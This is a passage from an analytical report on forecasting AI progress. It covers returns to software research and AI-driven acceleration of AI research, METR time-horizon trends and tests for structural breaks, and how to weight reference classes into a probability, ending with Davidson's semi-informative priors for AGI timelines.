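With the smaller effect, progress at an *r* of 1.2 barely accelerates, as each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. Most of the rapid progress in Forethought's forecast comes from the initial speed-up when AI replaces human researchers. Forethought assumes that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and that software progress then becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold speed-up that lasted a year would bring four years' worth of AI progress at the recent rate, even if *r* were exactly 1.

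After adding uncertainty about the limits of software, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. It calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. A forecaster who takes *r* from other software still needs separate evidence for the initial speed-up, because solvers and chess programs can't provide it.

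### How uncertain research effort affects *r*

An error in measuring research effort directly changes the estimate of *r*. By the quick method, an *r* of 1.45 for computer vision implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If research effort actually grew 2.5-fold a year, because of company engineers who don't publish or larger experiments, *r* would be about 1.0.

It is also unclear whose work to count. For chess, Erdil and colleagues note that effort could mean the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count often grows far faster than the broad one, which makes *r* look lower. Progress can also increase effort, because people join a field when it looks promising.

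For the American economy, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The two rose so closely together that 66 years of data contain only about as much information on their separate effects as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues did find a statistically significant effect for the chess program Stockfish. This is a reason to trust the chess estimate more than the others, even though computer vision is more like AI research than chess is.

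### Whether a shortage of computation would stop the acceleration

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If every new idea needs a fixed amount of testing, adding a million AI researchers would only make the wait for chips longer.

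Forethought instead assumes that thinking can partly replace experiments. In its model, 100 times as much thinking on the same chips counts as ten times the research effort, before allowing for researchers getting in one another's way. It is hard to tell from the historical record which assumption is better, because AI companies hired people and bought chips at the same time. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the two effects using changes in the relative prices of labour and computation, but their findings were inconclusive.

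The chess estimate measures research effort by the number of tests, which use computing time. Doubling the cumulative number of tests less than doubled efficiency. If AI supplied more ideas for Stockfish but no more tests, progress would probably be slower than the estimate suggests.

Forethought gives several reasons why fixed hardware might not prevent an acceleration. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computation, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. AI researchers could find bugs before starting an experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little computation, such as writing better instructions for existing models.

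AI researchers interviewed for the scenario *AI 2027* guessed that with a tenth of the computation they would make progress only 40% more slowly. However, Forethought's automated laboratory would have about 900 times as much thinking for the same number of chips, which is far beyond what those researchers were asked to imagine. The Chicago team also found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop, which weakens the case for small experiments. Computation would most plausibly be a partial bottleneck, which would lower *r* but still leave extra researchers some use.

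Training each new generation of models also takes time, often months. Forethought replies that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, after a 30-fold gain, they could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. If this is right, training time would delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

Both reports hold hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software. In practice, better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips, which makes an acceleration more likely than the fixed-hardware calculation suggests.

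### How returns fall near a limit

No program can improve forever on the same chips, so *r* must eventually reach zero. Forethought guesses that when AI first automates all AI research, software will still be able to improve by a factor of 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>. Part of this estimate comes from comparing the 10<sup>28</sup> arithmetic operations assumed for training such a system with an estimated 10<sup>24</sup> for a person's lifetime of learning. The rest comes from guesses about how much more efficient than people a perfect learner could be, such as a factor of 3 to 300 from better teaching material.

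These are weak foundations for a forecast. Forethought acknowledges that Epoch AI had not found examples of training-efficiency gains much larger than 100-fold. In Forethought's model, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling, so an initial value of 1.2 drops to 1 after a sixth of the doublings that remain before the limit. Progress in other software suggests that the fall could be less regular. Linear-programming solvers improved rapidly for about 15 years and then slowed sharply, so a forecaster cannot count on a gradual decline to warn of a slowdown.

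Progress can also stall because AI improves only some parts of the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a growth spurt. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no computation at all, the total would fall only by half. AI is likely to help most with tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as making code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Faster algorithmic progress could then raise scores in programming and mathematics long before it affected most other work.

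### How much AI contributed to AI research by 2026

Until AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency does not double research effort. Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if *r* times the number of doublings in effort per doubling in efficiency is greater than 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors roughly calculated whether AI had met this condition by September 2026.

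They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, so *r* was 1. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale Ho and colleagues built from many tests. Their figures imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points must then double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

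The estimate of how much each point actually raises productivity comes mainly from Anthropic. In the system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and his co-authors spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% a point. They therefore concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening. At 9% a point, *r* would have to be above about 1.8 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

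The fourfold figure is self-reported and, according to the paper, very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Gains on an engineer's own tasks also overstate the gain in overall research, because research needs computation as well as labour.

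The conclusion is also less certain because the 9% is an average, and recent models may have added more per point than early ones. If three-quarters of the logarithmic gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 13%. The conclusion also depends on *r*. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. But effort may also have more than tripled. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months.

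Anthropic's other reports also suggest a growing contribution. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But more code does not necessarily mean more progress, and choosing well between research options is only one part of a researcher's job.

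In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. This share could rise steeply without research going much faster, for example if researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 addresses the pace of research more directly and reports no sustained doubling due to AI. Both are Anthropic's assessments of its own work. A speed-up of less than twofold would be consistent with the system card, so a forecaster can keep AI's existing trend for the near future but should allow more room for earlier dates than for later ones.

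## Dividing AI's own record by period, task and method

A forecaster who relies on AI's own trend still has to choose which data to measure it from. The data can start in 2019 or 2024, cover programming alone or many kinds of work, and include every language model or only those that reason at length before answering.

### The starting date

The best-known record is METR's series of time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time skilled humans need for tasks that an AI system completes with 50% success. METR times paid professionals on most of its tasks. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

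The horizon is an average over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The last column below gives an extrapolation from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. This requires log<sub>2</sub>(167 / 16), or about 3.4, doublings.

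| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Wait for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 665 days |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 443 days |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 300 days |

METR's measured time horizons reached about 16 hours in the spring of 2026. If we count from the start of April, the one-month horizon would arrive in late January 2027 at the fastest of these rates, June 2027 at the middle one and late January 2028 at the slowest.

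The three periods overlap, so the table understates how much the rate changed. The figure for 2019 onwards includes the fast recent years. METR also had to reuse its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Revising the tasks also changed the rate, even though most of the models stayed the same. The new estimates were 35% and 57% lower for two versions of GPT-4 and 55% higher for GPT-5, which made the line through them steeper. For models since 2023, the revision alone shortens the extrapolation by almost four months. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A later correction to its fitting method had a smaller effect. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, based on a METR results file with 26 models.

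The extrapolation also begins at the point where measurements become unreliable. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, can finish tasks that take humans about one working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (110 days).

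This allows a check of the January rates. Five months after a horizon of 16 hours, they give horizons of about 27, 35 and 52 hours, from slowest to fastest. A 40-hour working week falls between the 35 hours given by the rate since 2023 and the 52 given by the rate since 2024. The check is rough because the tasks changed in between and the 16 hours was close to the limit of the old set. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September and the doubling time stays at 110 days, the horizon would reach one month around April 2027.

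### How to test a proposed break

Later starting dates give faster rates in METR's table, which suggests a structural break. AI's record contains several possible breaks. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of training computation into three eras. Training computation doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010, and about every six months after the arrival of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. From late 2015, companies also built a separate group of models that used 10 to 100 times as much computation as others of the time. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that progress on its Capabilities Index sped up by about 90% in April 2024.

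Such breaks are easy to find by accident. If an analyst tests 20 possible dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%. The problem is worse for technologies whose shocks are permanent and carry over from year to year, as in Farmer and Lafond's data, because a few lucky years in a row look like a new trend.

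One protection is to make a broken line pay for its extra flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, does this with the formula

BIC = *n* ln(*RSS* / *n*) + *k* ln *n*

where *n* is the number of observations, *RSS* is the sum of squared errors and *k* is the number of quantities fitted. The analyst prefers the line with the lower BIC. A single break adds two quantities, its date and the new slope. With 12 models, the break must therefore reduce the squared errors by at least 34% to be worth including. With 40 models, 17% is enough. This penalty treats the date like any other fitted quantity, which may be too lenient after a wide search. A stricter test is to simulate many series that have no break but are as volatile as the real one, search each of them in the same way, and count how often a break as large appears.

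Another protection is to test the break on data that was not used to find it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve this way. It fitted each curve to the early part of a record, measured how well the curve predicted later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Epoch AI chose its main test, the prediction error over the following six months, before comparing the curves.

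It applied the method to its Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

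This is good evidence that progress sped up on three of the measures, but weaker evidence that a forecaster could have predicted it. For time horizons, the first line was fitted to data up to January 2024, before any reasoning model existed, and nobody could have fitted the second until several such models were out. The April 2024 date is about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. That gap could be noise, since models come out at irregular intervals, or something other than reasoning models could have started the acceleration.

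A break in a trend is more believable if someone named its cause before looking at the data. The largest recent claim of a break partly meets this condition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came after 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

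Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy already defined a threshold at which AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic had therefore named this possible cause before METR's test, although the version of the policy she cites took effect nine months after the supposed break.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also judged that hiring, new data and a single research breakthrough might have started it but could not have sustained it. METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

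A jump can also look like a change in rate. Suppose an index rises steadily by 10 points a year, except for one extra 10-point jump in the middle of a two-year record. A straight line fitted to the whole record has a slope of 17.5 points a year, and a forecaster who projects it will overestimate the index in every later year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that Anthropic's public models alone could show one jump, at Claude Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate. The unreleased models, which only METR and Anthropic could examine, make that reading hard to sustain.

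Naam also argues, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that much of Anthropic's faster progress was catching up with the leading companies. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Both are reasons not to apply the factor of 1.9 to AI as a whole. A forecast for Anthropic's next models should give the break considerable weight, but a forecast for the best model from any company should rest on an industry-wide series.

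### Whether growth is faster than exponential

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. If doubling times keep shrinking, growth is faster than exponential, and long-range forecasts change completely.

METR fits an exponential curve, which matched the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. A hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at a definite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown, small changes in the data would change the estimated ceiling greatly.

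Epoch AI had another year of data but concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Several curves that bend upwards, even on a logarithmic scale, predicted time horizons about as well as its two straight lines.

The two positions differ mainly on whether the growth rate changed once or keeps changing. Epoch AI's lines for reasoning and other models are each straight on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth, and growth looks faster than exponential only where the record passes from one line to the other.

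The answer matters little for short forecasts. Suppose the first doubling takes 130.8 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (an invented rate).

| Starting from 16 hours | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (3.4 doublings) | 443 days | 391 days |
| 16,384 hours (10 doublings) | 1,308 days | 852 days |
| No limit | never | 1,308 days |

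If doubling times shrink, the one-month horizon arrives only seven weeks earlier than if they stay constant. But by the time constant doubling times have produced ten doublings, shrinking ones have produced infinitely many. The two cases are very hard to distinguish using data on the first few doublings, so a forecast that relies on the second column needs a causal argument as well as a good fit.

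Cotra argues that AI's speed-up of AI research could compound, but the time horizons do not yet show this. If doubling times had kept shrinking, the one reported in November should have been shorter than the 88.6 days in METR's earlier January table. It was longer, at about 110 days, although the two figures come from different tasks.

Measuring horizons in hours may also make their trend curve upward. A two-hour task needs much more planning than a five-minute one, but people may find a 2,000-hour task little different in kind from a 1,000-hour one. If so, horizons would grow faster once they were long, even if the underlying skill improved steadily.

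### Different tasks, different trends

METR compared time horizons in several domains in 2025. It found similar exponential trends but very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If two domains improve at the same rate, the one with the shorter horizon trails the other by a fixed time. A domain whose horizon is 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or about two years at 130.8 days per doubling. A forecaster can then use the programming rate and measure only the starting level in the new domain. If the rates differ, the delay changes over time, and the programming trend can't reliably date progress in the new domain.

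If one general ability explains most test scores, a broader measure would remove the need to choose a domain. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* relies on this assumption, and models that score high on one test do usually score high on others.

Much of that agreement may reflect scores rising over time. Suppose scores on two tests both rise by 10 points a year for four years, and each model's scores vary independently around those trends with a standard deviation of 5 points (invented figures). The two scores then have a correlation of about 0.84 across all the models, but none among models released on the same day. A strong general factor in a record that spans several years therefore does not show that a model ahead of its time in mathematics will also be ahead in biology. To test that, the forecaster has to compare models of similar age.

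Average scores across many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks, because independent surprises cancel out. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen used training computation to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much computation as those he had fitted. His average error was about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and about 18 points for individual tasks in the wider BIG-Bench collection. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers models from before the reasoning era and treats pre-training computation as the only source of progress.

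A smaller error is useful only if the average measures what the forecaster wants to predict, and the measures can disagree. WeirdML showed no acceleration, while the other three measures did. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend.

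The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best on such tasks. METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results show that models are currently weaker at tasks that depend on judgement. Showing that they also improve at a different rate on such tasks would require results from the same tasks at several dates.

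OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence on the rate for real work, because it tracks research tasks the company's staff gave to AI agents. In October, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. A single trend for "AI research" would hide these differences.

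Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He finds that agents could handle research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for faulty or ambiguous tasks. Estimates that convert capability-index scores into METR horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates imply.

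The second finding depends heavily on the success rate. The table's figures come from fitting METR's type of curve to the two longer groups of tasks that OpenAI reported, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
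| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon would take more than a year and a half to double. The two grew at different speeds because success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, meaning the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones.

The 80% figures are fragile because they extrapolate from results on two groups of long tasks down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer group had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would barely have changed. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as their confidence grew, which would hide some improvement.

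On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If the two trends differ on real work, a forecaster who wants to know when agents will be reliable should not add a fixed delay to the 50% trend. Naam's gap of more than 30-fold is a strong reason to measure the level of performance on the actual work, but weaker evidence that progress on that work is slow.

### Reasoning models as a class

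A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its developer trains it to do this well by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's two lines suggest that such models belong in a separate reference class. A plausible reason is that earlier models improved mainly by learning to predict more text, whereas reasoning models can also improve by practising on problems with checkable answers.

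The boundary between reasoning models and their predecessors is somewhat blurry. Epoch AI points out that within a few months developers began to use more computation when running models, increased reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. Because these changes came together, the data are not enough to tell which of them mattered. Reasoning models also begin with the same training on large amounts of text as their predecessors, so improvements in that stage carry over.

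*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do when they must answer at once, without written reasoning (chain of thought, or "CoT"). On 43 sets of questions, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019. METR's horizons have grown much faster, which suggests that writing out intermediate steps and using tools contributed a large part of the faster trend.

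GPT-6 Astra then broke the slow trend too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling a year from three minutes, reaching that range would have taken two to four years, but Astra came out within months. The median forecast from data up to April 2026 was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is imprecise because Astra answered nearly all the questions correctly, and the full range runs from 8 minutes to an hour. But even 8 minutes would have been well ahead of the trend. A forecaster who had put answers without written reasoning in a separate, slow class would have missed this jump.

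Reasoning models' fast rate of progress may not last, even if they form a new class. Suppose reinforcement learning begins with 1% of a developer's training computation and its share grows tenfold a year (invented figures). After two years it uses the whole computation budget, and from then on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as that budget does. The rate measured during those two years would include the one-time benefit of shifting computation to a new use. A forecaster can reasonably treat the jump in level as permanent while giving the steeper slope less weight in forecasts more than a year or two ahead.

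### When splitting the record helps

Dropping old data removes a bias but adds noise. If models are evenly spaced and their errors are independent, the variance of a fitted rate is inversely proportional to the number of models and to the square of the time they cover. Keeping only the recent half of a record halves the number of models and the time covered, so the variance rises eightfold and the standard error 2.8-fold. If the rate changed halfway through the record, a line fitted to the whole record has a slope midway between the old and new rates, which makes it a biased estimate of the present rate. The recent half gives a better estimate when that bias is larger than about one standard error of the slope fitted to the recent half.

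METR's figures correspond to 1.9 doublings a year since 2019, 2.8 since 2023 and 4.1 since 2024. If the interval around the 2023 figure is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 0.3. Moving the start from 2019 to 2023 changes the rate by 0.9, or three standard errors, so that split is worth making. METR gives no interval for the rate since 2024, but that period is about half as long as the one since 2023, which suggests a standard error of around 0.8. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 changes the rate by 1.3, or about 1.6 standard errors. The later start is probably still an improvement, but by a much smaller margin, and by less still for anyone who picked 2024 because it gave a fast rate. These comparisons are approximate because METR's intervals mainly reflect its choice of tasks.

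When a split is this uncertain, the forecaster can partially pool the two periods instead of choosing between them. Weighting the rates since 2023 and since 2024 equally gives 3.5 doublings a year, or one every 106 days, close to the 110 days reported in November.

It makes sense to separate tasks that a computer can check from tasks that need human judgement, because the difference between them has a known cause in how developers train models. Giving every test its own rate would mostly fit noise, and so would splitting the record in several ways at once. Dividing the 26 models in METR's results file by three periods and two methods makes six groups, but two are empty because there were no reasoning models before 2024. The other four average six or seven models each, and one unusual model can change the slope of a line through so few.

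## Combining several groupings and checking them against the past

A forecaster can group the same records in several ways, so it is easy to start with the date they want and pick a class that supports it. Someone who expects slow progress can cite compilers, and someone who expects fast progress can cite language models since 2024. In online debates about AI, people call this "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's class with a different one and neither can use the historical record to show which is right.

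### Reference class tennis

One such debate concerned the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that progress is usually gradual in fields where many people work. A critic replied that this depends on how the field is defined. Few people were building heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers began, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any sudden jump, a defender of gradual progress could define the field narrowly enough to make it look neglected. A good reply was to count failures as well as successes, by looking at all start-ups, not only those that overtook large companies. Fixing the members of the class in advance also prevents people from choosing cases to fit their conclusion.

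Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a forecaster is only drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. He argued that the experiments supporting reference classes concern cases that are alike, such as how late a person will finish this year's Christmas shopping. His test works well for narrow classes, but new cases pass it too easily when the class is very mixed. Software's rates of improvement vary so much that a language model's rate hardly stands out. A class that varied also gives little help in choosing a date.

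Daniel Kokotajlo criticised the term "outside view". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviewed what a large forecasting tournament had shown about accurate prediction, and afterwards he wanted people to use the outside view much more. Two years later he wanted them to stop using the phrase, because they were also applying it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averages of several models, and the feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The evidence for reference classes does not extend to all these other habits, but the shared name made them look equally well supported. He recommended that forecasters name the method they are using, so that listeners know to ask which class it relies on and why.

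Kokotajlo said he loved reference classes, so his disagreement with their defenders was narrower than it looked. One defender argued that because people reason badly about complicated social events, a base rate can improve a forecast even if it isn't very reliable. Participants in forecasting tournaments also have many possible classes for each question, yet the best of them do well.

The same defender gave an example from AI. Some people had argued that human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power, because AI had reached the intelligence of insects at about the time computers reached the computing power of insects. But Hans Moravec had already announced insect-level intelligence around 1990, and Nick Bostrom had dated it to the 1970s. The defender took this record of similar claims as a reason to doubt the new one.

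The success of tournament forecasters is good evidence that people can forecast questions that resolve within a few years, because they can learn from their mistakes on such questions. It is much weaker evidence that people can forecast AI several decades ahead, because nobody has had the chance to learn from mistakes at that range.

### From a list of classes to a probability

A forecaster can reduce the temptation to pick a convenient class by listing the candidates, and the reasons for each, before calculating what any of them implies. Suppose the question is whether the computation needed for a given AI result will fall tenfold within three years. It would have to fall about 2.2-fold a year on average, which is a log rate of ln 10 / 3, or 0.77. The table's inputs are illustrative, though the two AI rates match the threefold and sixfold estimates of algorithmic progress.

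| Class | Reason for including it | Mean log rate | Spread | Chance of a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run software | Programmers find better methods for a fixed task | 0.5 | 0.3 | 19% |
| AI's longer record | The same kind of system over many years | 1.1 | 0.4 | 80% |
| A faster recent estimate | Models closest to present ones | 1.79 | 0.8 | 90% |

Each probability is the share of a bell curve that lies above 0.77. For software, 0.77 is about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability is 19%.

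The next step is to hindcast each class from several past dates, using the same formula and measure of error, because a class can do well from one date by chance. For linear programming, a hindcast from 2003 would have shown the danger of projecting the fast years forward. AI's longer record allows only a few such tests, and the recent estimate, which looks most relevant, allows almost none.

The forecaster then gives each class a weight and adds up the weighted probabilities. Weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, in the order of the table, give

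0.3 × 19% + 0.5 × 80% + 0.2 × 90% = 63%

Someone who trusts the software record more might choose weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which give 50%. Moving 0.1 of the weight from AI's longer record to the software record lowers the answer by about six percentage points.

Kokotajlo complained about forecasters who combine several views using weights chosen by intuition, and his complaint applies to this calculation too. Publishing the weights at least lets readers substitute their own. The answer should also come with the range that reasonable weights produce, so reporting 50% to 63% here would be fairer than reporting either figure alone.

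Forecasters should also average the probabilities, not the rates. With the first set of weights, the average log rate is 1.06, at which a tenfold gain takes 2.2 years. With the second, it is 0.87, and the gain takes 2.6 years. Both times are within the three-year limit, so a forecaster who reported only the average would seem to predict success, even though the chance of missing the target is 37% with the first set of weights and 50% with the second.

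How much the weights matter depends on the size of the target.

| Gain within three years | Software | AI's longer record | Recent estimate | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 82% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 10-fold | 19% | 80% | 90% | 63% | 50% |
| 100-fold | under 0.1% | 14% | 63% | 19% | 12% |

The classes nearly agree about a twofold gain, so their weights matter little there. For a 100-fold gain, almost two-thirds of the 19% probability comes from the recent estimate, although that class has only a fifth of the weight. Forecasts of extreme progress depend mostly on the fastest class and on how much its members vary. Leaving that class out, or casually giving it a low weight, therefore largely determines the result.

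The inputs for each class also need checking. The mean of 0.5 for software is generous. Ten of the measured software records can be written as yearly gains, and if we take the middle of each range, their log rates average about 0.34 with a spread of 0.23. With those figures, software's chance of a tenfold gain falls from 19% to 3%, and the two combined forecasts fall to 59% and 42%. Yearly shocks have less effect here. If each year's progress varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 (an invented figure), the original forecasts become 63% and 52%, because the shocks raise the slow class's chance of success and lower the chances of the fast ones.

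Overlapping classes can also distort the combined forecast. A forecaster who listed five versions of AI's record beside one class of other software, and weighted all six equally, would give AI five-sixths of the weight without arguing for it. It is safer to divide the weight between AI and other software first, then divide AI's share among the versions of its record.

When new data arrive, the forecaster should multiply each class's weight by the probability that class gave to the data, then rescale the weights to add up to one. Suppose the next four years bring an average log rate of 1.1, which matches AI's old average, again with yearly shocks of 0.6. That result is about 2.3 times as likely under AI's longer record as under either of the other classes. Weights of 0.5 on software, 0.4 on AI's longer record and 0.1 on the third class would become about 0.33, 0.61 and 0.06. This rule works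 only with data that the forecaster did not use to build the classes. For example, AI's past threefold growth cannot count as evidence for a class whose mean came from that growth.

### Events that have never happened

Forecasters cannot use a rate of improvement to predict when an event will happen if nobody knows what level of performance the event requires. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) addressed this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He asked what a person should have believed in 2021 knowing only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI.

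Davidson started with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and assumes at first that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures, the probability of success in the next trial is 1 / (*n* + 2). With 64 years of failure to build AGI by the end of 2020, this gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But the same rule implies that AI's founders had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which Davidson considered far too high.

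He therefore replaced the initial 50% with a lower first-trial probability, 1/*N*, and chose *N* by looking at reference classes. He called the result a semi-informative prior. In its main version, the chance of success within the next *m* years after *n* failures is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *N* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, that is 16 / 379, or 4.2%. With *N* = 2, the formula gives Laplace's 20%.

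The table lists the four classes that Davidson used. The last column applies the formula to each first-trial probability.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | below 8.9% or 4.2% |
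| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 successes in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. He used the second class to check the method. He counted ten transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build and expected fewer than 0.5 successes among them in a decade, so the same reasoning should not assign a high probability to each. The third class is based on two transformative events in all of history. For the fourth, AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year.

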